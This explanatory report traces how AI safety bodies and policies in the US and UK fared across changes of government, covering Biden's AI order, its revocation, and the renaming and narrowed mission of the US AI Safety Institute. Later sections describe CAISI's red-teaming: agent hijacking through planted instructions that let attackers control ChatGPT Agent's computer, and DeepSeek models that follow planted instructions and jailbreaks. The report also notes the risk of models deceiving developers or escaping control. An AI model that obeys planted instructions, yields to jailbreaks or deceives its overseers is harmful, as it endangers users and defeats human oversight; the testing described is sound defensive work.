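# How long AI safety positions in government last when governments change

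## What are AI safety positions in government, and how can they be lost?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Since 2023, people who work on it have gained influence inside governments, chiefly in the United States and the United Kingdom. How long that influence lasts has depended a good deal on its form. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed a broad order on AI, and his administration set up a US AI Safety Institute alongside it. Donald Trump revoked the order, along with others, on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (Federal Register, 2025).

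The institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), still exists under its third name. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change followed Trump's order of 29 September 2026 making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). On 24 November, the institute was inviting public comment on a draft testing guide in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

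### The kinds of position

A position is any order, body, budget line, post (a single job), agreement, published standard or law through which people concerned with AI safety influence a government. Every kind of position can be ended, and the act required ranges from one signature to a vote in both houses of Congress.

An executive order is a US president's written instruction to federal agencies. Any later president can revoke it alone by signing another, and can revoke many at once. According to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, Trump rescinded 78 Biden orders and memoranda in a single document on 20 January 2025. Presidents also keep some orders they inherit. In the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump notified Congress that he had rescinded Biden's AI order, but that the national emergency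 over cyberattacks, which Barack Obama had declared by order in 2015, remained in effect.

An order cannot change a statute or supply money. For example, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the September order on "Super Intelligence" covers websites, reports, letters and other non-statutory documents. It leaves the US Code's definition of "artificial intelligence" unchanged, so Trump had to ask his science adviser to draft new wording for Congress to consider.

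Congress creates a government body or sets its tasks through an authorisation, and funds it for a year through a separate appropriation. Undoing an authorisation takes another law, which the president must sign unless two thirds of each house override a veto. H.R. 9363 is one attempt to give the AI institute an authorisation. The bill's June 2026 text, from the House Science Committee (2026), would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" by statute. Some authorisations expire by themselves. As of July, the core legal protections for companies that share information under a 2015 cybersecurity act were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). A budget line is even less secure, because Congress can end it by leaving it out of the next appropriation.

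Many AI safety bodies have no statute of their own, so the head of the department that houses them can rename, merge or close them by announcement. The U.S. Department of Commerce renamed the US AI Safety Institute this way, without a vote in Congress, in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*.

AI safety positions in government are of three kinds. Political appointees are chosen by the current leadership and expect to leave with it. The president can remove most of them at any time without cause. Congress has given some appointees, mostly on regulatory boards, fixed terms or protection from removal, but in 2020 and 2021 the Supreme Court struck down that protection at two agencies led by a single director (Congressional Research Service, *Presidential Transitions*, 2024). Career officials are hired on merit and expect to stay. An agency can dismiss them only for cause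 and through set procedures, or by abolishing their posts. The Trump administration has created a job category, Schedule Policy/Career, that removes most of this protection from career officials whose work influences policy. Temporary posts, such as fellowships that place scientists in an agency for a year or two, end on a set date unless the agency renews them.

CAISI's agreements with AI companies are voluntary, so either side can withdraw, and new political leaders can insist on new terms. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let CAISI test models before release. It also said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the commerce secretary's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan. A published standard tells companies or agencies how to do something, such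 as how to measure the extra ability a model gives to someone attempting a dangerous task. The agency that issued a standard can withdraw or replace it, though companies that have already adopted its methods can keep using them.

### Five ways to lose a position

A position is lost most visibly when a president revokes an order, Congress repeals a law, or a party cancels an agreement. The position has no force from that day, but what agencies did under it may last longer. When Trump revoked orders in January 2025, he had to separately instruct two White House officials to review what agencies had done under them and to rescind or amend it "as appropriate".

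A changed mandate is harder to measure, because the body continues and only its purpose changes. NIST launched its AI Safety Consortium in 2024 as a forum for companies and universities on measurement for AI safety, and membership grew from about 200 organisations to about 280. In May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety" from the name, changed the scope and asked existing members to sign an amendment accepting the new terms, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. One of the consortium's six new task groups covers chemical and biological security, so some of the old concerns remain. Outsiders cannot tell how much safety work the change ended, because NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings or results.

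Government work can lose its funding without anyone deciding to end it. NIST also runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws, though this is not an AI safety body. In February 2024 the contract for adding details such as severity ratings lapsed. NIST promised to clear the resulting backlog by September of that year, but FedScoop reports that it grew from about 13,000 flaws in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025. The database stayed open but stopped doing much of what its users needed. The lapse began under Biden and continued under Trump, so the change of government alone does not explain it.

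A body can lose its staff while keeping its budget and its legal basis. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Politicization of Federal Leadership* reports that the Senior Executive Service, made up of the most senior career officials, shrank from 8,127 members at the end of the Biden administration to 5,837 in January 2026. This 28 per cent fall came through resignation, retirement and dismissal. The Partnership is a nonprofit that campaigns for a professional civil service and is alarmed by the figures, but the counts come from the government's personnel office.

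The last way to lose a position is to be left out of decisions. Officials can do this without acting against the body, by taking the question to somebody else, and outsiders can easily miss it.

### Three tests of survival

Whether a position still exists is a weak test of its survival. Legal survival means the position still exists on paper, working survival means it still does its original work, and influential survival means this work still affects decisions.

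In June 2026 CAISI passed the legal test but, on the evidence of that month, failed the test of influence. It was part of NIST, had a director and, by NIST's count in May, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Then on 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency the job of building a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", to which the order's voluntary scheme for early government access applies. The three agencies must consult officials including the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

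Later that month Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Budd asked them to let the centre continue its work alongside the NSA's and to publish where possible. The letter is evidence that the reports worried an ally of the president, but it does not confirm them.

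Some facts suggest that CAISI still has influence. The June testing process covers only cyber capabilities, and the institute's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists biological and chemical weapons among the risks it evaluates. The page also carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the institute did not stop publishing altogether, at least on foreign models. In October the White House was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials into its own offices, according to a report by the news site The Information that Reuters relayed in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and spoke of bringing the centre's leadership closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions.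 The move would give those three people more influence, but it is less clear whether the institute would gain any. A judgement about influence therefore needs a date, which a judgement about legal existence usually does not.

### How transitions differ in Washington and London

A transition is a change in the governing party, its leader, or control of the legislature. The same kind of transition puts very different numbers of people out of work in the two capitals.

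A new US president replaces the top layer of the whole government, about 4,000 political appointees. The Partnership for Public Service says that presidents can make more than 4,000 appointments, while the Congressional Research Service counted approximately 3,700 political appointees in 2024. Nobody has an exact number. The Center for Presidential Transition's *Presidential appointments are hard to track and growing* notes that the government's official list for 2020 omitted 276 posts that need Senate approval. Roughly 1,200 posts need that approval, including agency heads and their deputies. Below them, in January 2026, were 770 political members of the Senior Executive Service and 1,835 holders of "Schedule C" posts, the highest Schedule C count in at least 40 years. Schedule C staff are the advisers, chiefs of staff and special assistants who work for senior appointees.

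Most political appointees step down when their president does. A few are asked to stay, as Defense Secretary Robert Gates was when Obama succeeded George W. Bush, but an appointed AI adviser should expect to leave with the administration. Career officials typically remain, though their new superiors may have campaigned against the work they did over the previous four years.

When the UK government changes, so do its ministers and their special advisers, who give political advice that permanent civil servants may not. There were a record 159 special advisers on 31 March 2026, up from 129 two years earlier under Rishi Sunak (Dunton, *Spad numbers rocket to all-time high under Starmer*, 2026). That is far fewer than the 4,000 political appointees in the American government, even allowing for its greater size. Almost everyone else in the UK government is a permanent civil servant who serves whichever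 government is in office. The staff of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) therefore have little reason to fear for their jobs after an election.

AI safety officials who keep their jobs can still get a new minister, department or instructions, and in Britain this can happen without an election. On 20 July 2026 Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister after the Labour Party changed its leader; the next general election need not take place until 2029, according to KIRO 7's *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade*. The new cabinet list in Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) has one minister, Jonathan Reynolds, in charge of business, innovation, science and trade, which includes UK AISI's field. On his first full day Burnham was already changing how government works, according to Johnstone's *New UK prime minister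 unveils plan to 'rewire government'* (2026). The US president rarely changes between elections, because that requires a death, resignation or removal from office.

The American calendar is more predictable. Biden's AI order ended in January 2025, when the presidency changed party. The Congress elected in November 2026 takes its seats in January 2027. A new Congress cannot revoke an executive order by itself or dismiss an agency's staff, so this date matters mainly for authorisations, appropriations and unfinished bills, which lapse when the old Congress ends and have to be introduced again. The next presidential term begins on 20 January 2029. The Constitution bars Trump from winning a third election, so his successor, of either party, will be free to revoke his AI orders and replace his appointees. An order that Trump signs in December 2026 therefore has about 25 months before the next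 term begins, compared with a little under 15 months for Biden's AI order.

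## What happened to Biden's AI order after it was revoked?

Agencies had spent almost 15 months carrying out Biden's order when Trump revoked it, and only some of their work survived. For example, AI companies no longer had to report to the government, but federal agencies kept the chief AI officer post that Biden had introduced.

### What the order required

Executive Order 14110, published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, and much of it concerns discrimination, workers, immigration, patents and health care. The instructions closest to AI safety are in section 4, which directed the commerce secretary to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well,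 at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, or escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

Until Commerce wrote its own technical definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies above the line had to tell the government about:

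- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour

Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had.

Biden could compel these reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from businesses for national defence. Most of the order's other instructions went to agencies. NIST was to write guidance on generative AI, and the National Science Foundation was to pilot a shared resource to give scientists computing power and data. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) was to set rules for agencies' own use of AI. Biden also asked his national security staff to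 draft a memorandum on military and intelligence uses.

### Which order revoked it

Trump revoked Biden's order in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, which he signed on 20 January 2025. The text is in the Federal Register, and both Trump's March letter to Congress and a note to the US Code in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* cite the same order. Other accounts say the revocation came in Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the later order in its online guide to AI policies as revoking both Biden's order and all actions taken under it. Trump himself wrote in December 2025, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that he had revoked his predecessor's policy "pursuant to" the later order.

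The later order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), did not revoke Biden's order. Section 5 describes Biden's order as already revoked, and none of the later order's clauses revokes anything by name. Its opening paragraph can mislead readers because it says that the order "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives".

Trump ordered a review of everything done under Biden's order rather than cancelling it all. His science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser had to identify any action that conflicted with, or stood in the way of, a new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed and, if that took time, grant every available exemption in the meantime. Actions that the review did not identify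 stayed in place.

The order did not require the reviewers to publish what they found, so outsiders have to trace each product separately. Trump also did not revoke all of Biden's AI orders at once. According to CounselStack, Biden's January 2025 order on building AI infrastructure lasted until July, when Trump revoked it in another order.

| Product of Biden's order | What became of it | Does it still do its original work in 2026? |
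|---|---|---|
| Company reports on large models, and the proposed Commerce rule | The revocation removed the instruction behind them, and Commerce had not made the rule final | No |
| One-off reports | Agencies had delivered most of them before January 2025 | Only as reference material, and 2024 findings about AI age quickly |
| NIST's generative AI guidance | NIST kept it as voluntary guidance, though Trump's AI Action Plan called for changes to the framework it extends | Yes, for organisations that choose to use it |
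| OMB memo on agencies' use of AI (M-24-10) | OMB replaced it in April 2025 and kept chief AI officers, inventories and risk checks | Mostly |
| OMB memo on agencies' purchase of AI (M-24-18) | OMB replaced it at the same time and added a preference for American products | Partly |
| National security memorandum on AI, October 2024 | Trump ordered a review but did not revoke it in January 2025 | Unclear |
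| Research resource pilot | The National Science Foundation continued it and in 2025 sought an operator for a longer-term version | Probably, though the evidence dates from 2025 |

### Had agencies already finished the work?

A common reassurance in January 2025 was that revoking the order would change little, because agencies had already done what Biden asked. This had some basis. In October 2024, Biden's White House announced that agencies had completed on schedule all of the more than 100 actions due in the order's first year. That was the administration's own count, but many of the reports and guidance documents were public, so anyone could check them.

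The work was not quite complete when the order was revoked, judging by its deadlines. The National Science Foundation had until 22 April 2025 to establish at least four new AI research institutes. Agencies had until 22 January 2025, two days after the revocation, to check whether their data could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Guidance on labelling official government content could have come as late as June.

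Some tasks were unfinished, but the bigger problem with the claim that the order's work was complete is that other tasks were never meant to end. Companies had to report "on an ongoing basis". Commerce had to keep updating the thresholds that decided which models were covered. Regulators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water, had to reassess AI risks at least once a year, and the homeland security secretary had to report annually on efforts to stop people ordering dangerous DNA. The claim was roughly right as a count of tasks, but it was wrong about the part that mattered most for AI safety, because the ongoing duties included the requirement that developers disclose what they were building.

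### Reports and guidance that outlived the order

The order produced reports on AI-related cyber risks to banks, on AI's effects on jobs, and on models whose weights anyone can download. Once published, these did not need a president's continuing support. A study of how AI could increase biological risks came out in March 2025, after the revocation. Biden had told the defence secretary to commission it from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The contract was already in place, and cancelling it would have taken a separate decision.

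NIST's guidance has remained more useful, because companies and agencies can still apply it. Biden asked NIST for a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and managing the harms an AI system might cause. NIST published the companion, its *Generative AI Profile*, in July 2024. It covers risks such as easier access to information about chemical and biological weapons, and suggests actions for each. NIST did not need Biden's order to keep the guidance available, because the framework predates the order and Congress had asked for it in a 2020 law.

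The AI Action Plan, which Trump had ordered on 23 January, came out in July 2025. Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan* counts more than 90 policy actions in it. One was for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. The plan did not ask NIST to drop its work on dangerous capabilities, which Biden's order had requested. NIST's draft testing guide of November 2026 is part of that work.

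A finished document is less likely to last when agencies have to act on it. Biden's order led the White House science office to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, so that suppliers would notice customers trying to obtain dangerous sequences. Agencies that fund life-science research were to require grantees to buy from suppliers that follow the framework. In May 2025 Trump told the science office to revise or replace it within 90 days. He wanted screening to continue, but researchers and suppliers now had reason to wait for the new version before changing their practices.

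### Why company reporting ended

Of everything the order produced, company reporting depended most on the president continuing to want it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), best known for export controls, sent out a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. The survey went to companies that BIS had identified as developing or planning to develop the AI models the requirement covered.

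BIS did not propose a rule to make the survey routine until September 2024, more than ten months after Biden signed the order. Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2024), companies would have notified BIS every quarter of any training run or computing cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions about security, ownership of the weights and red-team results, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

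The reporting burden was small. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced, and that reporting would take them a combined 5,000 hours or so a year. It expected the number of companies to grow as the technology advanced, so the government would probably have learned more from the reports each year.

The comment period on BIS's proposed reporting rule closed on 11 October 2024, and the rule was still unfinished when Trump took office 101 days later. Regular reporting had not become a legal requirement, so there was no regulation to repeal, and BIS never had to justify ending the reports, seek public comment or defend the decision in court.

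BIS still listed the reporting rule under "Final Rule Stage" in September 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). The listing is weak evidence that anyone meant to finish the rule. BIS had probably carried it over from an earlier agenda, since the publication marked new items with an asterisk and this one had none. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a policy database entry, marks the rule as never finalised, but it is based on a copy from November 2024 and so cannot show what BIS did later.

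Finishing the reporting rule would probably have kept it on the books for a while but done little to keep it enforced. In its last days the Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion rule", which controlled the export of advanced AI chips to most of the world. Months after issuing it, BIS still listed its rescission as pending on the same agenda, because an agency has to go through a formal process to remove a rule it has published. By then BIS had already announced, in May 2025, that it would not enforce the rule. Finishing the reporting rule might still have been worth doing, since a later administration could have resumed enforcing it if it remained on the books.

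Much of the legal basis for the reports remains. The power to demand information comes from the Defense Production Act, and Obama delegated it to Commerce in a 2012 order that Trump left in place. A future president could therefore restart the reports without a new law, if Congress has kept the act's temporary powers in force. The reports still ended in 2025 because the act allows the government to collect this information but does not require it to. Unlike the reports, which companies had to provide, the early access to models under Trump's June 2026 order is voluntary.

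### Why chief AI officers stayed

OMB's two memos fared much better. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin, describes M-24-10 as guidance for agencies using AI and M-24-18 as requirements for agencies acquiring it. Trump's order of 23 January gave OMB 60 days to revise both "as necessary" to fit the new policy. OMB issued the replacements, M-25-21 and M-25-22, on 3 April, ten days late.

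OMB's new memo on AI use kept most of the old structure. Each agency still has a chief AI officer and publishes a yearly inventory of its AI uses, and large agencies still have a board of senior officials to govern AI. Agencies must still test and monitor AI that affects people's rights or safety, which the memo now calls "high-impact" AI. They had until April 2026 to put the required safeguards in place. OMB dropped the specific steps against algorithmic discrimination and placed more weight on adopting AI quickly. The new purchasing memo still covers protecting government data and avoiding dependence on a single vendor, but it also tells agencies to favour AI made in America.

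Part of the explanation is that these duties were older than Biden's order. Trump had required inventories of AI uses in Executive Order 13960 of December 2020, and Congress wrote them into law in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. Revoking Biden's order could not end a duty that Congress had imposed. The legal basis for the officers was weaker. Biden's order cites no statute that requires agencies to have one, and it bases their responsibilities partly on Trump's 2020 order and partly on a Biden order on racial equity, which Trump revoked on the same day as the AI order. What OMB dropped in April was broadly what had lost its legal basis.

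Older roots cannot fully explain which parts of the order survived, because the company reporting requirement also rested on an older law, from 1950, and it did not survive. The chief AI officers were also useful to the new administration. Biden had asked them both to manage the risks of AI and to promote its use, and Trump wanted agencies to use more of it. A president who wanted less AI in government might have abolished the post even though it had its origins in Trump's first term. The inventories are safer because ending them would take an act of Congress.

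For AI safety, the survival of the memos is a modest gain. They govern how a benefits office or a veterans' hospital uses software, and their checks can prevent harm to the people those agencies deal with. They give the government no information about what an AI company is training, or whether its next model could help someone make a weapon.

The research resource pilot survived for similar reasons. The idea came from a task force that Congress set up in the 2020 AI law, and giving scientists more computing power fits the Trump administration's goal of American leadership in AI. In the 2025 action plan, Trump's officials called for sustaining the resource long term. The table omits the US AI Safety Institute because Biden's order did not create it.

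### The national security memorandum

The fate of the national security memorandum is the hardest to establish. OMB's memos did not apply to military and intelligence systems, so Biden's order called for a separate document to cover them. Biden signed that memorandum on 24 October 2024. It made the US AI Safety Institute the main contact for companies willing to have their models tested, and required the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

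Trump did not rescind Biden's national security memorandum on AI on 20 January 2025, but he ordered his national security adviser that day to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend by 6 March which to rescind. The review he ordered on 23 January could also cover the AI memorandum, because it was a product of Biden's AI order. Neither order required officials to publish their recommendations, and presidents can keep decisions about national security memoranda classified. The memorandum's formal status in late 2026 is therefore uncertain, and anyone relying on it as binding would need to check with the agency concerned.

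Some of the order's content has returned in a new form. In June 2026, Trump ordered classified cyber testing that gives the National Security Agency a role similar to the one Biden gave it in a 2024 memorandum. This does not show that the memorandum is still in force, because Trump's officials could have reached the same arrangement independently. The agency already had the secure facilities and the expertise in cyberattacks that such tests need.

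## What did the US AI Safety Institute keep and lose in 2025?

In 2025 the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) lost its director, its name and part of its mission, but it kept its place in NIST, its testing work and its agreements with AI companies. Neither Biden's AI order nor his national security memorandum had created the institute.

### What the institute had built by January 2025

The Commerce Department announced the institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed his AI order (*Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). NIST would run the institute, which would "support the responsibilities" that the order gave the department. Congress had not passed a law creating it, so its legal basis was the commerce secretary's decision to assign the work to an existing agency.

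Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, chose the institute's leaders in early 2024. The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had advised the Biden-Harris transition team, and NIST (2024) described her as a driving force behind the domestic parts of Biden's AI order. Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, became head of AI safety.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta joined the institute's consortium, but Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla did not (Meyer 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*). The institute arranged access to models through separate agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which it announced on 29 August 2024 (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Each company agreed to a framework for giving the institute major new models before and after their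 public release. In return, the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The two institutes later published joint tests of models that were not yet on the market.

In November 2024 the institute also began chairing TRAINS, a taskforce on AI and national security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, the Department of Energy with ten of its laboratories, and the Department of Homeland Security among the founding members. The members would build tests together and share expertise that NIST lacked, such as on nuclear and radiological weapons. So several security agencies had a stake in the institute's work by the time Trump took office.

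The institute's budget was small. IFP, a think tank that wants Congress to spend more on the renamed institute, puts its funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million. Congress appropriated up to $10 million of that, and the rest is half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology. The loan was made before the renaming, partly to test models for "dual-use capabilities", meaning abilities with both civilian and military or criminal uses. The funding continued under the new name because the testing it paid for continued.

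### The losses of early 2025

Kelly left on 5 February 2025, a year after her appointment, according to a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal (2025). NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year to run a private standards organisation. As a result, neither the institute nor NIST, its parent agency, had a permanent head in February, when the new administration began cutting staff.

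The institute was also losing its standing. Its staff were not invited to the Paris AI summit that month, where Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". On 19 February, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people and described the institute as "gutted" (*Scoop*, 2025). Meyer wrote the next day that it seemed "effectively done for".

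The threat was serious because the institute was new. New federal employees usually serve a probationary period of about a year, during which an agency can dismiss them more easily, and most of the institute's staff were still in theirs. Axios (2025) noted that nobody yet knew whether the administration was targeting AI safety work or just dismissing the people who were easiest to fire. The institute could have lost most of its staff either way, since a body that has recently hired most of its experts can lose them in a general cut even if nobody in the new government has an opinion about AI safety.

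The actual cut was much smaller. On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, 42 of them from the offices that administer semiconductor subsidies, according to unnamed sources cited by Axios (2025). That leaves at most 31 in the rest of NIST. The sources said no technical staff were dismissed, which would exclude the scientists and engineers who test models. Axios gives no separate figure for the institute and does not count people who resigned because they expected to be fired. The institute's known losses are therefore its director and an uncertain number of other staff. Christiano still held his post in mid-2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

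### The old mission beside the new one

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced the institute's new name, CAISI, on 3 June 2025. The table compares the six tasks the U.S. Department of Commerce set out that day with the institute's 2023 founding announcement. Where the founding announcement did not cover a subject, the table gives what the institute did in 2024.

| Subject | US AISI, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 | Result |
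|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, especially the evaluation of the most advanced models | Serve as industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research | Changed |
| Guidelines | Standards for the safety, security and testing of models | Guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help with voluntary industry standards | Kept for security |
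| Dangerous capabilities | Tests of advanced models for national security and public safety risks | Unclassified tests for national security risks, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical ones | Kept |
| Company agreements | Voluntary memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Kept |
| Other federal agencies | TRAINS taskforce | Joint work with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Kept |
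| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | None | Dropped |
| Harms already occurring | Testing environments that would help researchers "address known impacts" | None | Dropped |
| Universities and civil society | Named as partners | Not named | Dropped from the text |
| Other countries | Align work with institutes in allied countries | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and seek American dominance in standards | Largely reversed |
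| Foreign AI systems | None in the founding text | Assess rivals' models, their spread, and possible backdoors or covert influence | Added |

The June text uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. But the institute kept the work closest to what this field calls AI safety, which is assessing whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. It lost its work on fake content and social harms. *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin, had also listed algorithmic discrimination and privacy among the institute's specialities, and neither is among CAISI's tasks. Whether the institute ended in June 2025 or only changed its name therefore depends on whether one cares mainly about discrimination or about biological weapons.

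In the June text, Commerce told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", which might narrow its testing in future. Cyberattacks fit this description easily, because testers can watch a model break into a practice network. It is harder to demonstrate in advance the risk that a more capable model might deceive its developers or escape their control, and waiting for a demonstration could be harmful. The text introduces its three examples with "such as", so it does not forbid research on these risks. The founding announcement did not mention loss of control, so CAISI did not lose an explicit task.

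Lutnick's comment sounded harsher than the list of tasks. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer be limited by "these standards". The institute had never had the power to limit anyone, since its guidelines and agreements were voluntary. In the same statement he wanted AI systems to meet American national security standards, and Carvao (2025), commenting the next day, found the language somewhat contradictory. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation concluded that the core mission was continuing. Its spokesman, MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, credited support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public. The list of tasks supports that conclusion for testing but not for international work. The institute had been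 aligning its methods with allies, and CAISI was now to resist their rules.

### What the AI Action Plan asked for

Seven weeks later Trump's AI Action Plan gave CAISI more to do. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan called for CAISI to work with the developers of the most advanced models to evaluate the models' national security risks, and to help write standards that prepare cyberattack response teams for incidents involving AI. It also called for CAISI to study Chinese models, publish the results, and help American developers protect themselves from attackers.

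IFP points out that the AI Action Plan tells agencies what they "should" do, which does not legally bind them. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed the section on testing but thought the plan's value would depend on later orders and on what agencies did with it. The plan also came with no funding. IFP later estimated that a minimal CAISI would need $26 million a year and that carrying out all its tasks would take $84 million. CAISI actually had about $15 million. IFP based its estimate partly on conversations with organisations that evaluate AI, and it has reason to estimate high because it is campaigning for a bigger budget. But even its minimal figure is more than one and a half times CAISI's actual funding.

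The plan still mattered to CAISI's survival. In January 2025 the institute was a Biden project that Trump had never endorsed. After July, anyone in the administration who wanted to close it would have had to explain who else would do the work that Trump's plan assigned to it.

### What CAISI did with American companies

CAISI continued to test American models. The best public account comes from OpenAI, one of the companies it tested. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes more than a year of joint evaluations of the cyber, chemical and biological capabilities of OpenAI's models. The evaluations began under Biden and continued through the renaming.

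In July 2025, the month after the renaming, CAISI's testers examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. They had early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. They found two new security flaws, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

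OpenAI's account is specific enough to establish that CAISI still had the staff and access to do difficult technical work, although OpenAI chose which examples to publish and had little reason to include tests that went badly or advice that it ignored. That September, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reported that Anthropic had also published improvements it made after CAISI's tests. UK AISI was a partner in the work, so the June text's hostility to foreign regulation had not ended cooperation with the British.

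### What CAISI published about Chinese models

CAISI published two model evaluations in 2025, both of Chinese systems. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which NIST published on 30 September, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions and tasks). The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow an attacker's planted instructions. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

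The old institute could have made those measurements without changing its mission much. The comparison of political content was new. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Lutnick presented the report as proof that "American AI dominates", although it also showed that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000 per cent since January.

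The second evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, followed on 12 December. CAISI judged the model, made by Moonshot AI, to be the most capable from any Chinese developer at the time of its release, but still behind the leading American models. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5 per cent.

Testing Chinese models is useful for safety, since anyone can download many of them and their developers have no agreement with CAISI. But the most capable models were American by CAISI's own measurements, and in 2025 it published no report devoted to one of them. The institute had published this kind of report with its British partner in 2024. The two published summaries also contain no results on whether models could help with biological or chemical weapons. CAISI may have had good reasons to keep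 such results private, but outsiders could not judge that part of its work.

### Why did the institute survive?

The institute still existed on 21 January 2025 because it did not depend on Biden's order, but that independence explains little about what happened afterwards. Commerce had presented the institute as support for the order, so the review that Trump ordered on 23 January could well have covered it.

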